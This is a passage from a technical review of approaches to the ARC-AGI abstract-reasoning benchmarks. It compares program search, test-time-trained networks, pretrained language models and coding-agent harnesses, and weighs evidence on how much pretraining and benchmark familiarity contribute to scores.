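Adding AlexNot to NVARC helps only if AlexNot solves puzzles that NVARC misses. The combined system's leaderboard score is 7.5 percentage points above NVARC's 24.0%, but the leaderboard uses the semi-private set and NVARC's score comes from the private set. If NVARC alone would also get 24.0% on the semi-private set, it misses more than half of the puzzles AlexNot solves. If it would get 28%, the gain shrinks to 3.5 points, or about a quarter of AlexNot's solutions. AlexNot probably does solve some puzzles that NVARC misses, but it is unclear how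 many.

Chollet and colleagues observed in 2024 that program search and direct prediction by a neural network tend to solve different puzzles, as their different weaknesses would suggest. Once a program search has found a rule, it applies it without error, even on a 30 by 30 grid, but it can't find a rule that needs an operation nobody wrote. A network that predicts the output grid directly isn't limited to a fixed list of operations, but it can learn a rule roughly and still fail the puzzle because one cell is wrong. Two program searches can also complement each other. MADIL solved 16 evaluation puzzles that Icecuber's program did not.

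The combined score is still far below the 87.22% that Frieder reports on the same leaderboard, so AlexNot may not improve the best current systems, even though it helped one from 2025.

### Choosing the operations

Hand-written operations can replace a great deal of training data. VARC had 400,000 Re-ARC examples from which to learn what mirroring, cropping and recolouring do, whereas a programmer can write each of these operations in a few lines. But the designers have to choose the operations before seeing the test puzzles. Both Icecuber's program and MADIL do much worse on the private set than on the training set. The private puzzles are harder, but one would also expect a drop if the designers had chosen operations that suited the puzzles they had seen.

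Ferré's list of what MADIL lacks shows how much knowledge has to be written by hand. MADIL has no good way to describe spirals or staircases, recognise overlapping objects, or express that one object touches another. It also has no if-then rules and can't define a rule that applies to its own result, as some puzzles require.

Each added operation makes the search slower. Going from 100 operations to 200 doubles the number of one-step chains but multiplies the number of four-step chains by 16, to 1.6 billion. Better guidance, as in MADIL and AlexNot, reduces the number a solver has to test, but the number of possible programs still grows exponentially with their length. Ferré doubts that more operations would be enough to solve ARC and warns that they could produce solutions that work nowhere else. Extra operations also count against a solver under Chollet's definition of intelligence, which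 takes into account how much built-in knowledge a system needed to acquire a skill.

AlexNot's general method carries over to at least one other field. A version called AlexNot-ODE rediscovers known differential equations in physics, biology and business from a few noisy measurements. Grid operations such as cropping don't help there, so a person has to supply new building blocks for each kind of problem. Case and Danger don't want the field to return to purely symbolic AI. They propose, among other things, having language models turn themselves into hybrids of neural and symbolic AI.

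## How pretrained models solve the same puzzles

For four years, ARC-AGI-1 was a standard example of a problem that bigger language models did not solve. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, GPT-4 scored close to 0%, and GPT-4o reached only 5% in 2024, while plain program search could have solved about half the puzzles. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored up to 87.5%. Two years later, a system built on a pretrained model scored 87% on hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, using the modest hardware the contest allows. The later systems do far more work on each puzzle than GPT-4o did, and they also start from models that have learned a great deal, including some things about ARC itself.

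### What o3 did

ARC Prize tested a preview of o3 on the semi-private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles in two settings. With six attempts per puzzle, it scored 75.7% at an estimated cost of $26 per puzzle. With 1,024 attempts, it scored 87.5% at $4,560 per puzzle. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per puzzle.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that o3 wrote 33.5 million tokens (fragments of text, such as a word or a digit) in the first setting and 5.7 billion in the second. Both totals average about 56,000 tokens per attempt, so the extra computation went into making about 170 times as many attempts, rather than reasoning for longer on each one. The extra attempts cut the share of unsolved puzzles roughly in half, from 24.3% to 12.5%.

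Chollet argues that a language model stores millions of small programs learned from human text. GPT-4 could retrieve and apply one of them, but a new puzzle usually needs a new combination. He thinks o3 searches through chains of reasoning until it finds a combination that works, probably with another model evaluating the candidates. He called this speculation because OpenAI had not explained how o3 works. The equal length of the attempts would also fit a simpler method, in which o3 tries each puzzle from scratch many times and then picks among its answers.

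Chollet also concluded that "you couldn't throw more compute at GPT-4 and get these results." He is probably right about a model that answers directly. But o3's score did rise with more computing power, which OpenAI used for answering rather than for pretraining.

OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained this o3 on 75% of the public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had no version without that training to compare it with. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored 53% at its medium setting, but it was a different model, so the difference between the two scores doesn't measure the effect of the ARC training.

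### Longer reasoning and checked programs

Developers train reasoning models with reinforcement learning. They give the model problems whose answers a program can check and let it write several chains of reasoning for each. Training then adjusts the weights to make the chains that ended in a correct answer more likely. Nobody has to write the reasoning by hand, and the model can pick up useful habits, such as testing a rule on every demonstration pair and starting again if the rule fails on any of them.

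Longer reasoning greatly improved the score of Qwen3.8-27B, a model anyone can download. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (Nguyen and Trinh, 2026) reports that ARC Prize measured 22.8% on the semi-private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at the model's low effort setting and 42.4% at a much higher one. The model has the same weights at both settings, so the gain comes from the additional reasoning. Not all long reasoning is necessary, though. Chollet and colleagues mention a puzzle that Gemini 3 Pro solved with 96 reasoning tokens, while the Deep Think version of the same model used 138,000 on it.

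A chain of reasoning in English can contain a mistake that the model doesn't notice. If the model writes its rule as a computer program instead, it can run the program on the demonstration pairs and see whether the outputs match. For the 2 by 2 puzzle in which one coloured cell spreads to the whole grid, a model might write:

```
def solve(grid):
    colour = max(max(row) for row in grid)
    return [[colour] * len(row) for row in grid]
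```

This program finds the largest number in the grid, which is the colour of the one coloured cell, and fills the grid with it. As with Ferré's programs, a program that passes the check can still fail on the test grid. One that looked for the colour only in the left-hand column would pass, but it would fill the test grid with 0s.

The search programs of Icecuber and AlexNot work in a similar way, but they can only combine operations that their designers wrote. A language model doesn't need hand-written operations. It can propose anything that Python can express, and it tends to propose sensible things first because it was pretrained on so much code.

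In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt had GPT-4o write many Python programs per puzzle and kept the ones that reproduced the demonstrations. This method scored 50% on ARC-AGI-1, compared with 5% when GPT-4o answered directly. Later systems also revise their best attempts. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) lists two. Jeremy Berman's system, which uses Grok 4 and evolves instructions in plain English, scored 79.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 29.4% on ARC-AGI-2. Eric Pang's, which builds a library of useful Python functions as it works, scored 77.1% and 26.0%, at an estimated $2.56 per ARC-AGI-1 puzzle.

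A harness is the software that surrounds a model, storing its notes, running its code and passing on its actions. According to The Decoder, the company Poetiq built a harness that has a model write code for each puzzle, runs and checks the code, has the model fix errors, and combines several independent runs. The harness raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54%, but it also raised the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31.

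### NVARC: a language model that trains on each puzzle

Greenblatt's and Poetiq's systems leave the weights frozen. NVARC, by Ivan Sorokin and Jean-François Puget, changes them for every puzzle, and it won the 2025 contest with 24.03% on the private ARC-AGI-2 set. It follows the design of the ARChitects, the team that won in 2024. Nguyen and Trinh describe the main steps:

1. **Fine-tuning.** NVARC starts from Qwen3, a pretrained language model with up to 4 billion weights, and trains it to write answer grids directly as text. The training data consists of 3.26 million augmented examples, which come from synthetic puzzles, Re-ARC and two smaller collections.
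2. **Test-time training.** For each hidden puzzle, the program trains the model again on the demonstration pairs.
3. **Search for candidates.** The adapted model writes out every answer grid to which it gives a reasonable probability.
4. **Ranking.** The program compares the candidates in several rotated or mirrored versions of the puzzle and submits the two best.

Step 2 would be slow if it changed all 4 billion weights. NVARC uses a shortcut called LoRA, which leaves each large table of weights W as it is and adds the product of two thin tables, so that the model computes with

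W + BA.

Only B and A change during training. If W has 2,560 rows and 2,560 columns, it contains 6.6 million numbers. NVARC uses a rank of 256, so B has 256 columns, A has 256 rows, and together they contain 1.3 million numbers. The program can discard them after each puzzle and start again from the fine-tuned model.

The search in step 3 works cell by cell. Suppose the model gives one colour a probability of 100% in every cell but two, and in each of those it gives one colour 70% and another 30%. There are four possible grids, with probabilities of 49%, 21%, 21% and 9%. If the cut-off is 10%, the search keeps the first three and abandons the fourth as soon as its probability falls below that. Drawing answers at random would often produce the first grid several times before finding the others.

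The ranking in step 4 works because a correct answer stays correct when you rotate the whole puzzle. Suppose the model gives candidate P a probability of 50% in the original puzzle but 1% in the rotated one, and gives candidate Q 20% in both. Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.5% for P and 4% for Q, so Q ranks higher. P probably scored high in the original because of how the grid happened to look when written as a line of text.

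Nguyen and Trinh later tried to improve NVARC with better data. The released model averaged 28.96% on the semi-private set. Further training on 1,920 records of real ARC puzzles raised this to 31.72%, and using the contest's processors more efficiently raised it to 33.06%. They also built 95,993 artificial puzzles. A program drew 12,000 rules from a grammar of grid operations and accepted each only if it behaved differently from all the others. None of the models they trained on these puzzles did better than the one trained on real puzzles.

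This is surprising because generated examples had doubled the score of Zhao and colleagues' small network. One difference is that NVARC had already trained on millions of synthetic examples. Another is that Zhao and colleagues generated new examples of ARC's own rules, which people had made up for other people to solve, whereas Nguyen and Trinh's rules came from a grammar. Their puzzles also look different, with the output having the same shape as the input in only 10% of pairs, compared with 70% in the public evaluation set.

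Their baseline also suggests that AlexNot added little to its combination with NVARC. If the combined system used the same released model, its score of 31.53% is about 2.6 points above NVARC's average. NVARC's score has a standard deviation of 1.94 points across repeated runs, so a gain of that size could be mostly luck.

### Coding agents on contest hardware

Nguyen and Trinh calculate that Qwen3.8-27B can write about 21 million tokens within the contest's limit of 12 hours on four L4 processors. That is 62,000 tokens for each of the roughly 340 test inputs, or about 88,000 per puzzle, roughly a quarter of what o3 used in its lower-compute setting.

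Frieder's 2026 system fits a much larger model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, into the same limits. This is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains hundreds of small networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. The model therefore runs quickly for its size but needs a lot of memory. Frieder gives the size as 176 billion weights (Nguyen and Trinh put it at 125 billion). At the usual 16 bits per weight, 176 billion weights take up 352 gigabytes, but the four processors have only 96 gigabytes in total.

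Frieder removed some of the experts and stored the remaining ones at three bits per weight instead of 16, then trained the compressed model to imitate the original. At three bits each, even the full 176 billion weights would take up only 66 gigabytes. The remaining memory has to hold the text written so far by every agent working at the same time.

The system then runs several agents on each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle. Each agent works in its own folder, writing and testing programs that turn the inputs into the outputs. The agents can't see each other's work, so one agent's mistake doesn't spread to the rest. Another agent, the refiner, inspects their solutions and revises the proposed answer grids. The system reached its 87.22% on the public leaderboard this way.

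Nguyen and Trinh used the same base model on the same hardware, also with fewer experts and a tool for checking programs, and reached 56.67%. The gap of about 30 points therefore comes from what each team built around the model and how they trained it further. Nobody has measured how much each difference contributes, and Frieder argues that no single component explains the result. For one of the submissions, Frieder also trained the weights with reinforcement learning on recordings of the agents at work, so the system does not rely only on what the model learned before it was applied to ARC.

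### The contest results of December 2026

ARC Prize announced the final results on December 4. Faisal reports that four teams scored above 85%, the threshold for the grand prize, on the private ARC-AGI-2 set. Yi-Chia Chen, who competed as Fields Model, won with 91.25%, nearly four times NVARC's winning score from the year before. Tufa Labs came second.

Faisal does not describe Chen's method, saying only that the year's progress came through symbolic reasoning and adaptation at test time. The top entries probably use pretrained models, as Frieder's does, since the article singles out the 76-million-weight model as trained from scratch. The winning programs are open source, so other researchers can check this and find out what each part contributes.

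### ARC-AGI-3 and the choice of harness

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports early scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7 on the semi-private games of ARC-AGI-3. By December 2026, the best scores were between 81% and 100%, depending on the harness.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
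| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Both columns refer to the semi-private games. *Tycho* (2026), a paper on another ARC-AGI-3 system, says this of ARC Prize's leaderboard. In the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and summarises the record when it gets too long, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

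OpenAI had pressed for this change in July. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders explain that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model still had its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as many tokens.

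ARC Prize replied, according to The Decoder, that it uses one standard setup without provider-specific settings to keep comparisons between models fair. That is a good reason to rank models by the Standard column. The adapter score seems more informative about whether a system can learn a new game. A person who forgot all their reasoning after every move would also do badly, and the adapter adds memory without giving hints about the games.

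Other harnesses add more than memory. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) reports 85.1% for the same GPT-5.6 Sol on the 25 public games. Its harness gives the model a page of instructions for the benchmark and has it predict the effect of each batch of moves, so every batch tests the model's understanding of the game. Since developers can study the public games, such a result may not carry over to the private ones. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026), which describes a similar system, acknowledges that only the private games can show whether its tools are general or have adapted to the public games.

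With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize found that the model turned each game into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track the state of play. In the Standard harness, the test cost less at maximum reasoning effort ($26,098) than at medium effort ($48,090), because the model finished the games in fewer moves.

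The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of relying on scale, thinks these symbolic rules vindicate his view that AI needs explicit models of the world. But in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) points out that nobody outside OpenAI knows how the system works or how robust the ability is.

### Have the models already seen ARC?

Training data drawn from much of the internet probably includes material about ARC. Chollet and colleagues found direct evidence of this when they tested Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC-AGI-2. Their prompt contained grids of digits and mentioned neither ARC nor colours, yet the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC's own software uses. The digits alone don't imply these colours, so the model must have learned the convention in training and recognised the format.

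This doesn't mean that the model had seen the test puzzles, because the public puzzles and the colour code appear in many papers and programs. But the hidden puzzles resemble the public ones, so a model trained on a lot of public ARC material can do better on the hidden puzzles without memorising any of them. Chollet and colleagues believe this is happening, but can't tell whether developers do it on purpose or how much it raises scores.

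They connect it to a broader thesis about "knowledge coverage", which holds that current reasoning models can reliably automate a task when the pretraining data covers the necessary knowledge and there is some way to check the answers. ARC puzzles now meet both conditions, since the internet is full of ARC material and the demonstration pairs provide a check. They argue that people don't depend on prior knowledge of a field in the same way when they reason about it.

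Hidden puzzles rule out the simplest form of the objection, which is that systems succeed by memorisation. Chen's score of 91.25% comes from the private set, which has never been sent to commercial models, and a system that had memorised the public answers would still have to find each new rule. In 2025, familiarity with the format also wasn't enough for systems to score as well on ARC-AGI-2 as on ARC-AGI-1, which has the same format. Vahdati and colleagues compared seven systems on both versions, and all of them scored lower on ARC-AGI-2, losing between 23% and 77% of their ARC-AGI-1 score.

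Special training on ARC doesn't seem to be necessary for a decent score. Qwen3.8-27B, a general reasoning model, scored 42.4% on the semi-private puzzles without further training. Nguyen and Trinh then trained it on 1,036 of its own correct ARC solutions. Their score within the contest's time limit eventually rose from 26.81% to 44.03%, but they attribute most of the gain to better use of the time and to checking programs. General models may also have been trained on ARC puzzles, however. OpenAI included them in the training of the first o3, and outsiders usually can't inspect a model's training data.

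ARC-AGI-3 offers a further test because its format was new in March 2026. Models that had certainly read about the older puzzles scored below 1%, so that knowledge did not carry over to the games by itself. New training data can't explain all of the later rise in scores, because GPT-5.6 Sol nearly tripled its score on the public games with the same weights. The jump to GPT-6 Astra is harder to interpret because OpenAI released that model about six months after the public games came out and had time to train it on similar games, whether or not it did.

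To settle the question, a developer would have to remove all ARC-like material from the pretraining data, train a large model on the rest and test it on hidden puzzles. Nobody has published such an experiment at the scale of the leading models. The small networks TRM and mdlARC also train on ARC-like data, and on almost nothing else. The pretrained models differ because they also train on other data, including a vast amount of code, and testing them on hidden puzzles can't show which parts of that data they need.

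## How much earlier training adds when other things are held fixed

Comparisons between finished ARC systems usually change several things at once. VARC and TRM differ in size, design, training data and computing time, so the gap between their scores doesn't show how much each one contributes. Adrien Deliège and Marc Van Droogenbroeck of the University of Liège varied the amount of earlier training on ARC's own puzzles while keeping each network's design the same. This ARC pretraining raised VARC's best score on ARC-AGI-1 from 35.50% to 40.00% and TRM's from 19.63% to 37.50%. There is less evidence on pretraining with photographs or video. There seems to be no comparable ARC test of pretraining on text, the kind that matters most to the dispute about scaling.

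### Measuring the amount of training

*Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC* measures training by the number of example pairs a network receives, counting repeats:

B = D × V × P

D is the number of original demonstration pairs. V is the number of versions of each puzzle, counting the original and its rotated, mirrored or recoloured copies. P is the number of times the network receives each version of each pair. TRM's usual ARC pretraining has 1,302 pairs, 1,001 versions and 100 presentations, so D × V × P is about 130 million. VARC's published recipe has 400,000 Re-ARC pairs, no extra versions and 100 presentations, so the product is 40 million.

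Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck left out Re-ARC, so both networks learned from the same 1,302 pairs. They tried pretraining on totals of 40 million and 130 million examples, counting repeats, with either 51 or 1,001 versions of each puzzle. A fifth condition had no pretraining. When the total is fixed, more versions mean fewer repeats. At 130 million, a network receives each version of a pair about 1,960 times with 51 versions but only 100 times with 1,001.

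They combined these five conditions with four amounts of test-time training, which makes 20 combinations per network. For a typical puzzle with three demonstration pairs, the network received either 15,300 or 300,300 examples, again with 51 or 1,001 versions. The network trained on each test puzzle separately, starting from the same saved weights each time. This is stricter than TRM's original setup, in which the network trains on the demonstrations of all the test puzzles together.

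### What ARC pretraining adds

The table shows scores on the 400 public evaluation puzzles with two guesses. "Short" and "long" mean 15,300 and 300,300 examples at test time. Each entry is the better of the results for 51 and 1,001 versions at that stage.

| ARC pretraining | VARC, short | VARC, long | TRM, short | TRM, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.12% | 35.50% | 2.38% | 19.63% |
| 51 versions, 40 million examples | 34.88% | 39.37% | 29.63% | 33.37% |
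| 51 versions, 130 million | 34.25% | 40.00% | 31.37% | 37.50% |
| 1,001 versions, 40 million | 28.75% | 35.75% | 28.75% | 34.63% |
| 1,001 versions, 130 million | 30.13% | 33.75% | 32.25% | 35.75% |

Pretraining improved TRM in all 16 comparisons and VARC in 13 of 16. The three exceptions all combined 1,001 versions in pretraining with long test-time training. Using 1,001 versions instead of 51 in pretraining made VARC worse every time but TRM slightly better in five of eight cases. Raising the total from 40 million to 130 million helped TRM every time but VARC only half the time. More ARC pretraining therefore doesn't reliably help, even when it comes from the same puzzles.

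Longer test-time training helped both networks in every comparison, with a median gain of 6.13 percentage points for VARC and 5.38 for TRM. But the long version took 149 to 198 A100 processor-hours for all 400 puzzles, compared with 10 to 18 for the short version.

Pretraining and test-time training can partly substitute for each other. With short test-time training, the best pretraining adds about 30 points to TRM's score and 9 to VARC's. With long test-time training, it adds about 18 points to TRM's and 4.5 to VARC's. A network can apparently get some of the benefit of training on other puzzles by training longer on the puzzle it is trying to solve. Nobody has tested whether even longer test-time training would close the remaining gap.

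Pretraining can also reduce the total computation needed. VARC's lightest pretraining run took 86.5 processor-hours. VARC then scored 34.88% with short test-time training, which brought the total to about 99 processor-hours. Without pretraining, it needed 198 processor-hours to reach 35.50%. Pretraining happens only once and cuts the time per puzzle from 30 minutes to about two, so it reduces total processor time after roughly 190 puzzles.

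It isn't clear why TRM depends so much more on pretraining than VARC does. VARC has 18 million weights to TRM's 7 million and treats a grid as an image from the start, so TRM may have more to learn about grids before it can learn a rule. Much of TRM's gain comes from producing correct answers that it otherwise wouldn't produce. The correct grid was among its candidates for 29.25% of the puzzles in its best run without pretraining, and for 50% in its best run with pretraining.

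### How far to trust these numbers

Each score comes from a single run, so the small differences in the table may be noise. VARC's gain of 4.5 points amounts to only 18 puzzles. It is also the difference between the best of 16 runs with pretraining and the best of four runs without it, which favours pretraining a little. It is much more certain that pretraining gives VARC some benefit, since all eight comparisons with 51-version pretraining showed a gain.

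Pretraining adds computation as well as data. A network pretrained on 130 million examples has used far more computation than one whose training starts with the test puzzle, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the extra computation from that of the extra data.

Two other results help put VARC's gain in proportion. *RoSeViT* (Liu and Shang, 2026) kept VARC's published training procedure and changed only the network, giving it separate parts for working out the rule and drawing the grid. This raised the ARC-AGI-1 score from 54.5% to 56.6%. VARC's best score with Re-ARC is also 14.5 points higher than its best score without it. As far as these figures can be compared, ARC's own training pairs help VARC more than the change of network does, but much less than Re-ARC's hand-written example generators.

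Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck tested only ARC-AGI-1, because VARC and TRM score only about 8% on ARC-AGI-2, too little to make testing on it worthwhile. *Slots, Transitions, Loops* (2026) offers some evidence on the harder ARC-AGI-2 puzzles from a different small network. One copy of the network started training on ARC-AGI-2 from random weights, and another started from weights already trained on ARC-AGI-1. The second learned faster and reached a substantially higher validation accuracy. Before this training, the experimenters erased everything the second copy had stored about individual puzzles, so it could not look up old ones. But the two benchmarks share many training puzzles, and the second copy had more practice on those.

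### What a network keeps from earlier puzzles

Embed-TTT, the follow-up to VARC that first adapts only the learned token, also works on another puzzle collection, ConceptARC. In *Implicit Rule Induction with Test-Time Task Embeddings in ARC-like Tasks*, Deliège, Beger and colleagues (2026) tested a VARC network trained on the ARC-AGI-1 training puzzles and Re-ARC. The network scored 33.3% with two guesses when they adjusted only the token, 53.8% with VARC's normal test-time training, and 57.1% when they adjusted the token and then the weights.

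Deliège, Beger and colleagues acknowledge that some of the ConceptARC puzzles may resemble ones the network trained on. They also found that, despite the extra examples, the network had not necessarily learned the simple transformations in two other puzzle sets, LUCD and Moves.

### Photographs

Pretraining on ARC uses the same kind of puzzle as the test. Pretraining on photographs is a better check of whether general experience helps, because photographs contain no ARC grids. Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Natural Image Pretraining Improves Abstract Reasoning*, with a system called Nat-ARC. Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck describe Nat-ARC as a real vision model that first learned from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, without using the labels. It then trained on each ARC puzzle at test time, much as VARC does.

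According to the title, the photographs help. Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck's summary supports this but gives no scores, so it doesn't show how large the gain is. VARC gets 35.50% from a single puzzle at a time, and a gain of two points from photographs would mean something quite different from a gain of 20. The gain also has to be measured against the same vision model with random weights, because that model differs from VARC in more than its training.

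If earlier training on photographs has a substantial effect, it would be hard to explain as familiarity with the benchmark. A network can learn from photographs that objects have edges and stay whole when partly covered, and that shapes can be symmetrical. These ideas are close to the core knowledge that ARC assumes.

### Video

*Rethinking Visual Intelligence* (Acuaviva, Davtyan and colleagues, 2025) compared a pretrained video model, CogVideoX1.5-5B, with a pretrained language model of similar size, Qwen3-4B. The video model generates clips by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. The researchers turned each demonstration pair into a short clip that shows the input grid for the first half and the output grid for the second. To answer a puzzle, the video model received the test input as its first frame and generated the rest of the clip, and the last frame was its answer.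 The language model received the same grids as text.

Both models trained on the demonstration pairs with LoRA, which keeps the original weights frozen and which NVARC also uses. With two guesses on ARC-AGI-1, the video model scored 16.75% and the language model scored 8.00%.

Acuaviva and colleagues seem to go too far in writing that this symmetry "isolates the impact of video pretraining on structured visual understanding". Both models are pretrained, and they differ in architecture and in whether they receive a grid as a picture or as a string of text. The format alone could matter a lot, since mdlARC lost 20 points when Vakde replaced its grid coordinates with ordinary text numbering. The study doesn't train the same video network from random weights on the same puzzles, which would be needed to isolate video pretraining.

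VARC scored 26.12% without pretraining and with short test-time training, which is higher than either score. This shows how little one can infer about pretraining from a pretrained model's score alone. It doesn't show that video pretraining is useless, because VARC used augmentation and voting, while Acuaviva and colleagues deliberately avoided knowledge specific to the puzzles.

Their results on ConceptARC, with three guesses per test input, also argue against a general advantage for video:

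| Model | Pretrained mainly on | Average on ConceptARC |
|---|---|---|
| Wan2.1-14B | Video | 41% |
| CogVideoX1.5-5B | Video | 33% |
| LTX-13B | Video | 24% |
| LTX-2B | Video | 19% |
| Qwen3-8B | Text | 24% |
| Qwen3-4B | Text | 24% |
| Llama3.1-8B | Text | 18% |

The two LTX models do no better than the language models. Acuaviva and colleagues suspect that LTX compresses its images so heavily that it loses details of the grid. The averages also hide large differences between kinds of puzzle. On puzzles about counting, CogVideoX scored 57% and Qwen3-4B scored 13%, but on puzzles about order, CogVideoX scored 7% and Qwen3-4B scored 27%.

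The best evidence that the content of pretraining matters comes from outside ARC. After 100 example mazes, the video model CogVideoX solved 94% of new ones, while the language model Qwen3-4B solved 0.5% and needed 5,000 examples to reach 92.5%. The language model did better on chess problems with a checkmate in one move, solving 56% after 1,000 examples compared with the video model's 22%. Acuaviva and colleagues think this is because text from the internet contains so much chess. Part of the difference on mazes probably comes from the format, since a maze is easier to follow as a picture than as text. But format can't easily explain why the language model does better on the chess problems.

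Familiarity with ARC probably doesn't explain the video model's score. *From Generation to Generalization* (2025), which describes an earlier test with CogVideoX1.5, reports that the model's pretraining included nothing resembling ARC.

### Text

Studies of language models on ARC usually compare models that differ in several ways. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026) acknowledges that its models differ in pretraining, capacity, context length and how they split text into tokens. It therefore reports a profile of each family and doesn't attribute differences between families to architecture.

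Some experiments on other tasks do compare pretrained weights with random ones. *Borrowed Geometry* (2026) took six layers from Gemma 4 31B, a language model from Google, froze them and trained only a small interface of 113,000 weights around them. The task was associative recall, in which a network must remember which items belong together. On the longest sequences, the frozen layers got about 5% of the bits wrong. A transformer with 6.36 million weights, trained from scratch, got 44% wrong, and guessing would give 50%.

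So training on text can help with a task that involves no language. But *Borrowed Geometry* describes the two networks as having matched capacity, which is hard to accept because six layers of a 31-billion-weight model contain far more than 6.36 million weights. The network trained from scratch also matched or beat the frozen layers on other tasks, including copying a sequence. Pretraining on text seems to help with some abstract operations and to be unnecessary for others.

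*What is an "Abstract Reasoner"?* found that unmodified language models did poorly on abstract reasoning tasks, but could do almost perfectly after training only the small part that encodes the input. Success on one dataset didn't necessarily carry over to another, though. The middle of a language model may well contain operations suited to these tasks, but we can't conclude from this result alone that they came from training on text, because a large network with random weights might also do well with a trained input layer.

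The order of training can matter as much as the amount. Shinnick and Saratchandran (2026), in *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity*, studied the opposite transfer, from abstract exercises to language. Before training a model on text, they trained it to add and remove items on a stack, a list that can only change at the top. These exercises took as little as 1% of the training tokens and improved the model by up to 3.9 points on MuSiQue, a test whose questions require several linked facts. Mixing the same exercises into the text was far less effective, and adding them after the text had no effect. A test that only adds ARC puzzles to a finished language model could therefore miss benefits that depend on when the model is first trained on such material.

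### The missing comparison

A direct test of text pretraining would train two versions of the same language model on the same ARC puzzles, one starting from its pretrained weights and the other from random weights. NVARC would be a good starting point because it already trains on 3.26 million ARC-like examples, enough for a network without pretraining to learn from. Both versions would need the same test-time training and should be tested on the same hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. The version with random weights should train until it stops improving, since it would otherwise score lower simply because it had trained less.

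A third version, pretrained on text without any ARC material, would separate the effect of general knowledge from the effect of familiarity with the benchmark. Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck's results suggest repeating the comparison with different amounts of test-time training, because with only one amount, the measured value of pretraining could be several times too high or too low.

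## Whether low-data systems match pretrained ones

On ARC-AGI-2, the best pretrained systems score far higher than any system trained from scratch. On the same hidden puzzles and hardware, the 76-million-weight model from the 2026 contest scored 35.69% and Frieder's pretrained system scored 87.22%. But the small model does about as well as an improved version of NVARC, the pretrained system that won the year before. Among systems that cost less than a cent per puzzle, those without large-scale pretraining have the best published results.

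Whether low-data systems match pretrained ones depends on the comparison. They could reach the same score on the same hidden puzzles, reach the same score for the same money, do equally well given the same total amount of knowledge, or handle an equally wide range of tasks. So far they match only weaker pretrained systems on score, and they handle a much narrower range of tasks. Nobody has properly tested the two kinds of system with equal knowledge.

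### The systems side by side

The table below gives ARC-AGI-2 results, including those for two versions of TRM and a solver built on pretrained models. ARC Prize trained one version of TRM itself. *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (McGovern, 2025) describes the other, a contest entry adapted to hidden puzzles. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) reports tests of the solver on both public and hidden puzzles.

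| System | Score | Puzzle set | Weights | Data besides ARC's own puzzles | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | 2% | Semi-private | 27 million | ConceptARC | $1.68 |
| CompressARC | about 4% | Unclear | 76,000 | None | Not reported |
| TRM, ARC Prize's run | 6.2% | Unclear | 7 million | ConceptARC | $2.10 |
| TRM, McGovern's entry | 6.67% | Semi-private | 7 million | ConceptARC | about $0.20 |
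| mdlARC | 7% | Public evaluation | 28 million (first version) | ConceptARC | $0.002 (on ARC-AGI-1) |
| AlexNot | 13.33% | Public evaluation | None | None, but hand-written operations | $0.000035 |
| 76-million-weight model | 35.69% | Semi-private | 76 million | Not reported | about $0.20 |
| CHARM | 46.7% | Public evaluation | 14 million | Examples from hand-written generators | Not reported |
| NVARC | 24.03% | Private | 4 billion | Internet text, ARC-like examples | $0.20 |
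| NVARC, improved by Nguyen and Trinh | 33.06% | Semi-private | 4 billion | Internet text, ARC-like examples | about $0.20 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | Semi-private | Undisclosed | Internet text, other data undisclosed | $2.20 |
| Land's solver | 72.9% | Semi-private | Undisclosed | Internet text, other data undisclosed | $38.99 |
| Frieder's system | 87.22% | Semi-private | 176 billion | Internet text, recordings of its own agents | about $0.20 |
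| Fields Model | 91.25% | Private | Not reported | Not reported | about $0.20 |
| GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | Semi-private | Undisclosed | Internet text, other data undisclosed | Not reported |

The cost of a contest entry covers only the run on the contest's hardware, not any earlier training. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* page puts the contest's computing budget at $50 for 120 puzzles, or $0.42 each. But one run answers both the semi-private and the private set, a total of 240 puzzles, so the cost is $0.21 per puzzle. This is close to the $0.20 that Chollet and colleagues give for NVARC.

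### Scores on the same hidden puzzles

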